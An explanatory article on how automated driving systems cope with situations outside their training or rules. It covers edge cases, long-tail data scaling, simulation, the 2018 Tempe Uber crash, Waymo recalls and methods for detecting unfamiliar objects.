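# How self-driving cars handle situations they were not trained or programmed for

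## What counts as a situation a self-driving car was not prepared for?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software can do all the driving, for a whole trip or part of one, with nobody on board watching the road. Most of those that carry the public are robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app. Some companies also run driverless trucks. Engineers call the hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the industry has adopted, advises against the term "self-driving", but BSI (2023), the British standards body, keeps it in its glossary because the public understands it.

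Developers train some parts of an ADS on recorded examples, write other parts as rules, and choose the roads and weather in which it will work, but they cannot prepare it for everything. The industry usually calls a situation that this preparation missed an "edge case". Tech Brew quotes Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, who calls edge cases "the unknowns". The term is loose. It covers several problems that need different remedies, and people also use it when a car fails at something ordinary. Tech Brew's own example of an edge case is the trouble that robotaxis from Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, have had with school buses. School buses are common, so a mistake near one is not evidence that the car met anything new.

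### One moment of driving

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling down a residential street at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres per second, when a child steps out from between two parked vans 20 metres ahead.

The sensors register the child first. In Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Claire Sands, a public affairs manager at Waymo, says the company's cars use lidar, radar, cameras and microphones. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo from 20 metres away comes back in about 130 billionths of a second, and many thousands of echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. Cameras add colour and texture, and microphones pick up sirens.

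Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects. It might list the child as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace, with a score for how strongly the data support that label. Prediction software then estimates how every object will move over the next few seconds. The child may keep crossing, stop, or run back, and the software assigns each possibility a probability. Planning software compares the car's possible paths (brake hard, or brake and steer around the child) and picks one that keeps clear of the child without hitting anything else. Control software converts that path into a steering angle and a brake pressure. The whole process repeats many times a second.

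In this sequence, the lidar only takes measurements, while software identifies the child, predicts the child's path and chooses how to adjust the steering. Sands attributes all of this to the lidar, which is fair shorthand for an audience at a motor show. An unfamiliar situation can cause errors at any of the three software steps, even when every sensor works perfectly.

Engineers write some of these parts and train others. Perception is almost always learned. Nobody has managed to write down what a child looks like in a cloud of points, so developers use neural networks, programs whose internal numbers a training process adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples. Prediction is mostly learned too. Control usually consists of equations. Older planners rely heavily on hand-written rules and penalties (stop at a red light, keep this much distance from a cyclist), while newer ones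 learn much of their behaviour from recordings of human drivers. Some companies train one network to handle most of the steps from camera image to driving path. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* describes Tesla's system as an "end-to-end" network of this kind that learned from video of people driving.

Gaps are harder to find in a trained network than in a set of rules, because an engineer can read the rules and look for a missing one, while no such list exists of the things a network will get wrong.

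### The task and its limits

SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, provides the standard vocabulary. The current edition (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. The 2016 edition of SAE International's *J3016* explicitly excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. By this definition, a passenger who types in a destination is not driving, and neither is a manager who keeps the fleet in the depot because of a storm forecast, although the manager's decision may do more for safety that day than anything the software does.

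The other idea is the operational design domain (ODD), the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer built the system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather. Real domains can be just as specific. According to Texas Public Radio, Waymo's service in San Antonio covers parts of the city inside a ring road called Loop 410 and does not use highways.

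At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the ADS performs the entire driving task inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person because it also handles its own failures inside its ODD. Driverless robotaxis and trucks are Level 4, so a robotaxi can travel with an empty driver's seat or no driver's seat at all. A Level 5 system would drive everywhere a human can, and no system does that.

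The 2016 edition of J3016 uses the term "fallback" for a Level 4 system's response when it cannot go on, either because a system failure affects the driving or because the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The automated driving system (ADS) must then either keep driving or reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found this term ambiguous, and people dispute how safe the condition is in practice. On a plain reading, neither case covers a strange object on a sunny street in the middle of the service area, because no component has broken and the car is still within its ODD. Dealing with the object is part of the ordinary driving task, and the system has to manage it whether or not anyone anticipated it.

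### Four kinds of surprise

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in a way that makes the model's output unreliable. Not every new input qualifies. No two camera frames are identical, and a network that recognises pedestrians will normally recognise one in a coat that appears nowhere in its training data. When an input is OOD, the model still produces an output. A simple classifier that can only output "car", "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "background" will assign one of those labels to a runaway shopping trolley, and the label will have the same form as a correct one.

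Most people picture an unknown object, such as an inflatable paddling pool blowing across a street. The perception software has no category for the pool, so it may report an obstacle of roughly the right size, misclassify the pool as a vehicle, or discard the sensor readings as noise. Even a good estimate of the pool's size doesn't show whether it is solid, which matters because a driver who knows it is mostly air would rather hit it than swerve into a bus.

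In other cases, the software recognises every object, but the combination is unfamiliar. For example, a robotaxi might follow a pickup truck carrying three upright stop signs in its bed. The perception software correctly labels them as stop signs. A planner that halts for any stop sign facing the car will then brake in moving traffic, because its developers assumed that stop signs are always fixed to the ground.

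A car can also be unprepared for a familiar scene whose meaning has changed, such as a green light where a police officer in the junction is holding up a palm towards the car. Officers, lights and raised hands may all be plentiful in the training data, and a rule to obey the officer is easy to write but much harder to apply. The software has to tell an officer from a pedestrian in a dark jacket, work out whether the gesture is for this car or the one in the next lane, and notice when it has ended, all of which a human driver does from context in about a second.

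The fourth kind is a routine problem that affects many cars at once. A robotaxi that meets a fallen tree can turn round and take another street. But if a windstorm brings down six hundred trees in an hour, the detours converge on the same few open roads, cars block one another, and any people who help the fleet remotely receive hundreds of requests at once. A test of a single car would not reveal this problem, because each car does nothing wrong on its own.

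Ed Olson, who runs the automated driving company May Mobility, makes a coarser distinction, between odd objects and human behaviour that calls for reasoning. His example of an odd object, in Tech Brew, is a person carrying a disco ball down the street. He thinks general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with such things, and says the human behaviour is harder to handle. Olson offers no measurements, so this is an insider's judgement about his own industry, though the example of the officer at the green light makes it plausible. His distinction also leaves out scale, which can cause a fleet to fail even when its cars see and reason well.

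### Three boundaries that people confuse

A situation can be outside a self-driving car's training data, have no rule written for it, or be outside the car's operational design domain. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false, but they are often used interchangeably as excuses.

The paddling pool is outside the training data, but it is inside the ODD because it is on a dry street in the service area. The rules also cover it, since any planner has some version of "do not hit things". Nobody chose the boundary of the training data, and the developer cannot look it up, because it depends on what the recording cars happened to pass and how well the network generalises from that.

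A situation can fall outside a car's programmed rules even when it is covered by the training data and lies within the service area. For example, a delivery van might break down in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle. The training data contain thousands of stationary vans, and the software describes the scene correctly. But the planner has an instruction never to cross a solid line, with no exception for a lane that stays blocked, so the car waits behind the van indefinitely. Because engineers wrote the rule, they can find the gap and add an exception, but that exception may later apply to a van that is only waiting for a light to change.

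The developer or operator sets the operational design domain (ODD), sometimes under pressure from a regulator, and can change it overnight without changing the software. Texas Public Radio reports that Waymo withdrew its cars from all highways after the California authorities banned them from highways in that state. That put even an empty freeway on a clear morning outside the ODD, although the cars' networks retained whatever they had learned about freeways.

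Software can easily check some limits of an ODD, such as whether a street is inside the mapped area. Other limits have no defined boundary that the software could look up. An ADS may be built for rain but not for floods, and a wet road can become a flooded one within a few metres where it dips. In 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo vehicle off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled its vehicles in May. An ADS can respect this kind of limit only if it perceives that it has reached it, so an exit from the ODD can become a perception problem.

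### Where help can come from

Developers can help a car in such a situation in three broad ways. The first is learning, which uses better training and models that can generalise or reason to help the ADS cope with what its data did not contain. The second is networking, which gives the car information from road equipment, other vehicles, maps and satellites. The third is human guidance, in which a person views the scene remotely and advises the ADS. In remote assistance, the ADS continues to drive.

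### How many driverless vehicles there are

How often self-driving cars meet situations they were not prepared for depends partly on how many cars are on the road, and the counts are uncertain. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact numbers and cites Bloomberg's estimate of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets elsewhere. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) cites an October 2026 Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that puts the whole fleet at roughly 4,000, with a goal of 8,000 by the end of the year. The two estimates are compatible, since Bloomberg's figures add up to at least 3,600.

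Texas is the exception, because the state keeps a public register of vehicles that operators may run without a driver. On 11 November 2026 it listed 1,302 Tesla vehicles and 1,297 Waymo vehicles, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). Of the Teslas, 573 were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Texas Public Radio later put Tesla's November total at more than 1,500, up from 42 in May. The register does not show whether a vehicle is in service or whether an employee rides along. Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities total roughly 500, well under half the number registered in November. The gap may be partly due to growth and partly due to registered cars that were not yet carrying anyone.

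The Chinese operators publish their own totals. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock exchange filing, reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports more than 2,300 at the end of October, within a Level 4 fleet of about 4,100. A fleet total may differ from the number of cars that drive with nobody aboard. Baidu publishes distance rather than fleet size for Apollo Go, the service that The Straits Times calls China's largest. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports about 34 million kilometres of automated driving in the third quarter, more than 390 million in total, and a presence in 30 cities.

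The four operators other than Apollo Go have somewhat more than 10,000 vehicles in total, though that figure combines press estimates, state authorisations and company totals. Rides are a more reliable measure in California, where operators report them to the regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides from those reports for September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. At that rate, an event that happens on one ride in a million would occur in California about every twenty days.

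## Why does more driving data not remove the surprises?

An event that happens on one Waymo ride in a million comes up in California about every twenty days. If a thousand different kinds of event were each that rare, the fleet would encounter about fifty such events a day. Engineers use the term "long tail" for this pattern of many kinds of event that are each rare but together common.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compared two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, to show how a long tail of many rare events limits testing. In both worlds, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and developers test for a billion miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. The test cars meet each kind about ten times, the engineers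 fix them all, and with luck none are left. The second world has 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The test cars meet about a thousand surprises, nearly all of different kinds. After the engineers fix those, about 99,000 kinds remain, and the average distance between surprises has risen only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The failure rate at the start is the same in both worlds, so a developer can't use it to work out which one the cars are in, but can check whether surprises repeat. If the same ones keep coming back, the list of surprises is short, and if almost every one is new, the developer has seen only a small part of the list. Koopman made up both sets of numbers, and he added a question mark on the slide that labels the real world a "heavy tail distribution".

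In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives a reason to expect something like the second world: ordinary things can combine in new ways. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go once the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. But a thousand ordinary things make about 166 million different groups of three, and if one in a thousand of those groups called for unusual driving, that would be more than enough to supply Koopman's 100,000 kinds.

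### How slowly a network learns the tail

More data shrinks the tail faster when the frequencies of events fall off more steeply. Theorists often assume a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind of event has a probability proportional to i^(-β), with β greater than 1. If β is 2, the tenth most common kind is 100 times rarer than the most common. With a smaller β, such as 1.25, it is only about 18 times rarer, and the tail is heavier, meaning that more of the total probability belongs to rare kinds of events.

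In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed a learner with a perfect memory, which can fail only on kinds of situation it has not seen before. After n examples, it has probably seen every kind whose probability is well above 1/n. Its error is the combined probability of the kinds it has not seen. If the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to k^(-β), with β > 1, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(-(β-1)/β). For β = 1.25 this is n^(-0.2), so halving the error takes 2^5 = 32 times as much data.

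Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) that recordings of human drivers are hard to learn from because, when more than one choice could be right, each recording shows only one. A driver who comes up behind a slow lorry, for example, may brake or change lanes. Even if a network has correctly learned to give each option a probability of one half, every new recording nudges it towards what that driver did. The nudges average out to zero, but they accumulate like a random walk, so the resulting drift grows with the square root of the number of examples.

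A rare case with probability p appears about pT times among T training examples, and each appearance pushes the network in the right direction. This signal has to outgrow the drift from the common cases, which is about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the network's input. The ratio of signal to drift is about p√(Td), which reaches 1 only when T is about 1/(dp²). The network therefore needs a hundred times as many examples to learn a case that is ten times rarer, while the learner with a perfect memory needs only ten times as many.

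What remains is to add up the tail. Let ε be the combined probability of all the rare cases that the network has not yet learned. In a Zipf distribution, the kinds beyond the i-th have a combined probability proportional to i^(1-β), so at the edge of what the network has learned, p is proportional to ε^(β/(β-1)). Substituting that into T ≈ 1/(dp²) gives

ε ∝ T^(-(β-1)/(2β))

For β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, and halving ε takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the data. The ambiguity of the recordings has squared the cost of the tail, and it does so for any β:

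| β | Data needed to halve the error, perfect memory | Data needed to halve the error, ambiguous recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times |

Baidu's Apollo Go has driven about 390 million kilometres. If all of that were training data, collecting 1,024 times as much would mean driving about 400 billion kilometres, which would take nearly 3,000 years at the service's pace in the third quarter of 2026.

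The share of driving that consists of rare cases the car has not learned falls this slowly. The crash rate is a different measure, because a car can brake safely for something it has not learned, and most low-speed mistakes injure nobody.

The result also rests on a very simple model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's network has one hidden layer and learns by plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network a little after each example. Nine tenths of the examples are of one common type, with labels set by a coin flip. The other tenth are rare cases that each have one right answer, and learning one does not help with the others. This last assumption is the hardest to accept for driving, because a network that has learned to brake for a cow has surely learned something about horses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse. They may be right about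 the noise from the random labels, but their model deliberately excludes generalisation between similar cases, which would help a network handle rare ones.

They also chose β = 1.25 rather than measuring it on roads. This value yields an exponent close to those they cite for large language models. With β = 2, the same derivation requires 16 times the data, which a growing fleet could collect. They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because they argue against end-to-end networks that learn from ever more recordings (Tesla's approach), and Mobileye sells a rival design.

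Measurements on real driving data don't settle how heavy the tail of rare situations is. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA studied how much more data a given improvement needs. They trained networks to predict a car's path for the next three seconds from camera images, using sets of recordings that ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours. Larger networks gained faster from extra data once the sets were large. But 91.8% of the recordings show a car keeping to its lane, so the results mostly concern routine driving. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that error falls roughly as a power law as computing power grows, so each further gain takes more computing power. It also notes that establishing such a law would require a far wider range of computing power.

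*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a small but more encouraging result. In simulation, driving improved steadily with more data for most manoeuvres. Reversing was so rare that its scores fluctuated, but collisions while reversing disappeared once the training set passed 5,000 scenes.

### Searching the logs for rare cases

The factor of 1,024 applies when developers add data in the proportions in which cases occur on the road, but they can choose a different mix. In the formula T ≈ 1/(dp²), p is the frequency of a case in the training set. If developers make a rare case a hundred times more common in that set, the number of examples the network needs to learn it falls by a factor of ten thousand.

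In data mining, developers search a fleet's recordings for rare cases and train on those more heavily. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Mobileye's tool for this, called Meteor. A vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, writes a description of about 120 words for each clip in a store of millions of hours of driving, and scores the clip for rarity and other properties. When the driving software fails on a clip, a second AI model generates a possible cause. In one example, the possible cause is that the software fails to detect pedestrians unless a head, a torso and legs are visible. Meteor then searches the store for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs the driving software on the clips it finds. If the software does much worse on those clips than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds the clips to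 the training data.

The method also changes what training minimises. Ordinary training reduces the average error, so a failure that affects one scene in ten million adds almost nothing to it, even if the scene is a motorcyclist lying in the road. Meteor identifies the scenario with the highest average error and concentrates training on it. Averaging within a scenario keeps one mislabelled clip from dominating.

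The method is sensible, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's own mathematics supports it. They give examples of what Meteor finds, but no failure rates from before and after its use. The tool starts from failures on clips that Mobileye already has, and it can only search for scenarios that it can describe in words. It can't search for a failure caused by a faint pattern in the light or the road surface that nobody has a phrase for.

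Koopman adds that finding the right examples may not fix the behaviour. He cites a Wired report that a school district tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, where it can be hard to work out which data will correct a faulty behaviour, but he calls this speculation.

### Generated scenes

If the logs don't contain an event, developers can stage one. Waymo (2016) described how its staff did this on a private test track. In one test, they came out of a portable toilet at the roadside, sometimes slowly and sometimes leaping out, while engineers varied the car's position and speed. These tests give sensor readings of a real person, but each variation takes a crew and a car.

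Waymo (2026) now generates such scenes with the Waymo World Model, a neural network it announced on 6 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge and varied collection of videos to generate three-dimensional scenes that a user can move through. The videos covered far more than Waymo's cars have filmed, so the model can produce an elephant in the road even if no Waymo has ever encountered one. Waymo then trained Genie 3 further to turn its two-dimensional knowledge into lidar readings like those from Waymo's cars.

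Engineers can type a description to change the weather or create a whole scene. They can set the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also change what the car does in a recorded drive, to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. The model can also convert dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo would have sensed there. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The announcement has no figures on how closely the generated sensor readings match real ones.

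*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from dashcam footage of real rare events. Dashcams usually record only the view ahead, while a driving model takes input from several cameras. The software estimates how the dashcam moved, in metres, and smooths out the jitter. A video generator then fills in the missing side and rear views. For the side cameras, it reuses the parts of the front image where the views overlap. For the rear cameras, it reuses earlier front images, which show what the car has since driven past. It invents only the parts of the surroundings that these images don't cover.

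Liu and colleagues tested whether such footage is useful for training by fine-tuning Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and text into a driving path. They then tested the model on 53 rare events in a simulator called AlpaSim. The test was closed-loop, meaning the model's driving determined which images it received next.

| Data added in fine-tuning | Driving score (higher is better) | Collision rate |
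|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Randomly chosen driving | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0.0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
| The same, plus Waymo clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The second row appears to be a version trained only on 10,000 randomly chosen drives. If so, ordinary data supplied about 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise, and the rare events with generated views added only 0.032. The collision rates appear to be fractions of about 18 events, not 53 (2 in 18 is 11.1%), so the drop to zero may be a difference of only two events. The comparison between generated and real side views is more informative. Their scores, 0.748 and 0.764, are close, which suggests that generated views can replace most of what extra cameras would have contributed.

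The last row shows that adding data can make some results worse. Adding the Waymo clips improved the scores for cyclists, work zones and uncommon vehicles, but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the Waymo clips containing too few scenes in which people or cones direct the traffic.

### Can a simulator produce an event that nobody thought of?

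Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". This still holds when a simulation is generated from a typed prompt, because someone has to think of a scenario, such as an elephant, before describing it. The people who write the prompts can miss even ordinary events. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that Waymo had not trained its cars for the power outage that stalled hundreds of its robotaxis in December 2025.

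Automatic search weakens the objection a little. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds, nothing happens if the leading car brakes hard, so nearly all random tests cover safe cases. A search that concentrates on the edge of the dangerous region can find combinations that no engineer would have listed. But somebody must first choose to vary distance and speed, and a search over those two will never find a dog on a leash stretched across the road, a case Koopman once encountered.

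Dashcam footage goes further because it records real events that neither Waymo's engineers nor Liu and colleagues have to imagine. It helps in the same way a larger fleet would, but events that are rare enough will be missing from these recordings too. Koopman expects generative AI to help with some unusual combinations but not to be sufficient.

Generated scenes are useful because they show what no camera recorded, but this also makes their realism hard to check. Liu and colleagues were able to compare their generated side views with real recordings of the same moments. The generated views fit together well, scoring 82 out of 100 for geometric consistency, while the best competing method scored 19. But their pixels differ a lot from those in the real images, with a typical error of between a fifth and a quarter of the full brightness range. The generator therefore produces a plausible street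 that may differ from the real one, and it could leave out a child who stood just outside the dashcam's view.

Other researchers check the traffic in a simulation rather than its images. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one formula to the behaviour of human and automated drivers, including its rare extremes, using datasets from several continents. Simulations based on the formula produced crash rates consistent with real crash statistics per million vehicle miles. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers make dangerous moves about as often as real ones, but it doesn't show whether a simulation reproduces what a lidar would register in a tornado. Developers most need generated scenes for rare events like this, but nobody has enough recordings to check those scenes against.

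A developer can still measure whether the tail is getting shorter. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes counting how often surprises arrive, leaving out ordinary software bugs and including odd behaviour that did no harm. If a test fleet meets a surprise every hour, passengers should expect about the same after launch. The rate can rise again when the outside world changes. Koopman thinks the target should be to catch enough surprises to make the remaining risk acceptable, and that the industry is easily a decade away from it, if it can get there at all. If the tail is even roughly as long as he thinks, cars will keep meeting things that no data set contained. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a car therefore needs some way to detect that it is facing a surprise.

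## How can a car detect an object it was never trained to recognise?

To respond to an unfamiliar object, a car's software must detect it and estimate where it is going, even if it cannot tell what the object is. In a fatal crash in 2018, a test car's software detected something almost six seconds before impact but did not correctly estimate where it was going until it was too late.

### The Tempe crash

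On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with an experimental ADS built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

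Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object (a vehicle in a lane normally follows the lane) and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

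| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
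| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software planned to steer round the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to check that the hazard was real and give the employee time to act. It did not warn her when the suppression began. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The employee had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

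The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and had roughly 50 metres left. Stopping within Uber's braking limits would have taken about 42 metres, so even a correct prediction that late could have prevented the crash, with little room for delay. But the classification kept changing, and each change made the prediction software start again without the object's earlier movements. The system had categories for both pedestrians and bicycles, but according to the NTSB, its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

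The agency gives the employee's inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's own simulation, which ran the crash data through a newer version of the software. That version labelled the woman a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

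### A towed pickup, and gates and chains

Later failures at Waymo happened at different stages. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and for an ADS the remedy is often a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), written by Waymo, describes two collisions with the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, leaving part of it in the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

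According to the recall, which covered 444 vehicles, the software may have wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move. A likely reason is that a pickup normally travels in the direction it faces, but this one was moving sideways. A detector that only flags unfamiliar objects might have missed the problem, because a pickup is a familiar object.

It is harder to tell which stage failed in collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. It attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection, but does not specify which applied in each collision, so some may have been perception failures and others planning failures. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA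 said that several of the incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

Waymo says the update it finished installing in December 2024 made such collisions much less likely. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the regulator closed its investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and an earlier one. But that same month, a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park and then drove into it at 2 mph, according to a copy of the crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Since the car stopped first, its software probably detected the arm and made the error afterwards.

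### Scores from the network itself

Most methods for detecting unfamiliar objects add a score to a network that already classifies familiar ones. If the score passes a threshold, the software treats the object as out-of-distribution (OOD).

The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. For each of K categories, the network produces a number called a logit, z, which is higher when the evidence for that category is stronger. The softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to 1:

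p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software uses the largest softmax probability as its confidence and flags the object when that confidence is low. This can miss unfamiliar objects because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Suppose a real car gets logits of 10, 6, 5 and 5 for "car", "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background", while a shopping trolley gets 4, 0, −1 and −1. The trolley's logits are all lower, indicating weaker evidence for every category, but the differences between them are the same, so the network labels both objects as cars with 97% confidence.

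The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The energy is about −10 for the car and −4 for the trolley, so a threshold of −7 would separate them. In practice, this depends on whether unfamiliar objects get low logits.

A different approach looks inside the network. Before it computes the logits, a network describes each object with a list of numbers, its feature vector f. From the training data, engineers calculate the average vector μ_k for each category and a matrix S that records how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category is then

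D = min_k √((f − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_k))

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. An object five standard deviations from every known category is probably something new. However, training shapes the features to tell the known categories apart, so they may leave out whatever makes a new object unusual. If the network can distinguish a car from a pedestrian by width alone, a trolley as wide as a pedestrian will have a small distance from the pedestrian category.

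Developers can also train on outliers, which means showing the network examples that belong to no known category. One version adds a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_known + λ · L_outlier, where L_outlier = −(1/K) Σ_i log p_i

The second term applies only to the outliers, and λ sets its weight. It is smallest when every p_i equals 1/K, so the network learns to spread its confidence evenly across the K classes when an object resembles the outliers. Choosing the outliers is difficult because engineers can collect examples such as prams and deer, but the car may meet something unlike any of them, such as a disco ball.

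### How researchers measure detection

Two measures appear in most of this research. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unknown objects that set off an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more unknown objects but usually adds false alarms too. Average precision summarises this trade-off:

AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_(n−1)) · P_n

The software ranks all objects from most to least suspicious, and P_n and R_n are the precision and recall for the first n of them. If two of ten objects are unknown and they rank first and third, AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. A random ranking has an AP about equal to the share of unknown objects in the test, so the same AP can be good on one test and poor on another.

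The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of negatives that a detector wrongly labels as positive when its threshold is set to find 95% of the positives. A lower rate is better. Some researchers count unknown objects as the positives and others count known objects, which changes what the number means.

### Comparing an object with a sentence

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses language to detect unknown objects in lidar data. It builds on CenterPoint, an existing network that draws a three-dimensional box around each object it finds, and leaves that network unchanged. For each box, the method combines the network's features at the centre of the object, a little information about the whole scene, and the box's position, size and orientation. A small trained layer converts these into a vector v of the kind that CLIP produces. CLIP is a model trained on pairs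 of images and captions, and its text half turns a sentence into a vector.

During training, an object labelled as a pedestrian is paired with a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", often with its coordinates and dimensions added, and the layer learns to bring the two vectors together. On the road, the software compares each new object with one stored sentence for every known category:

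s = |v| · max_i cos(v, t_i)

The cosine is close to 1 when v points the same way as the sentence vector t_i. If s is below a threshold, the software flags the object because it matches no known description well enough. CLIP's text model doesn't have to run in the car, because the sentence vectors never change.

Kösel and colleagues ran the test on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, and held back nine categories of object from training. They count known objects as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of unknown objects mistaken for known ones when the threshold accepts 95% of known objects. They tried two versions of CenterPoint, one that groups lidar points into small cubes (voxels) and one that groups them into vertical columns (pillars).

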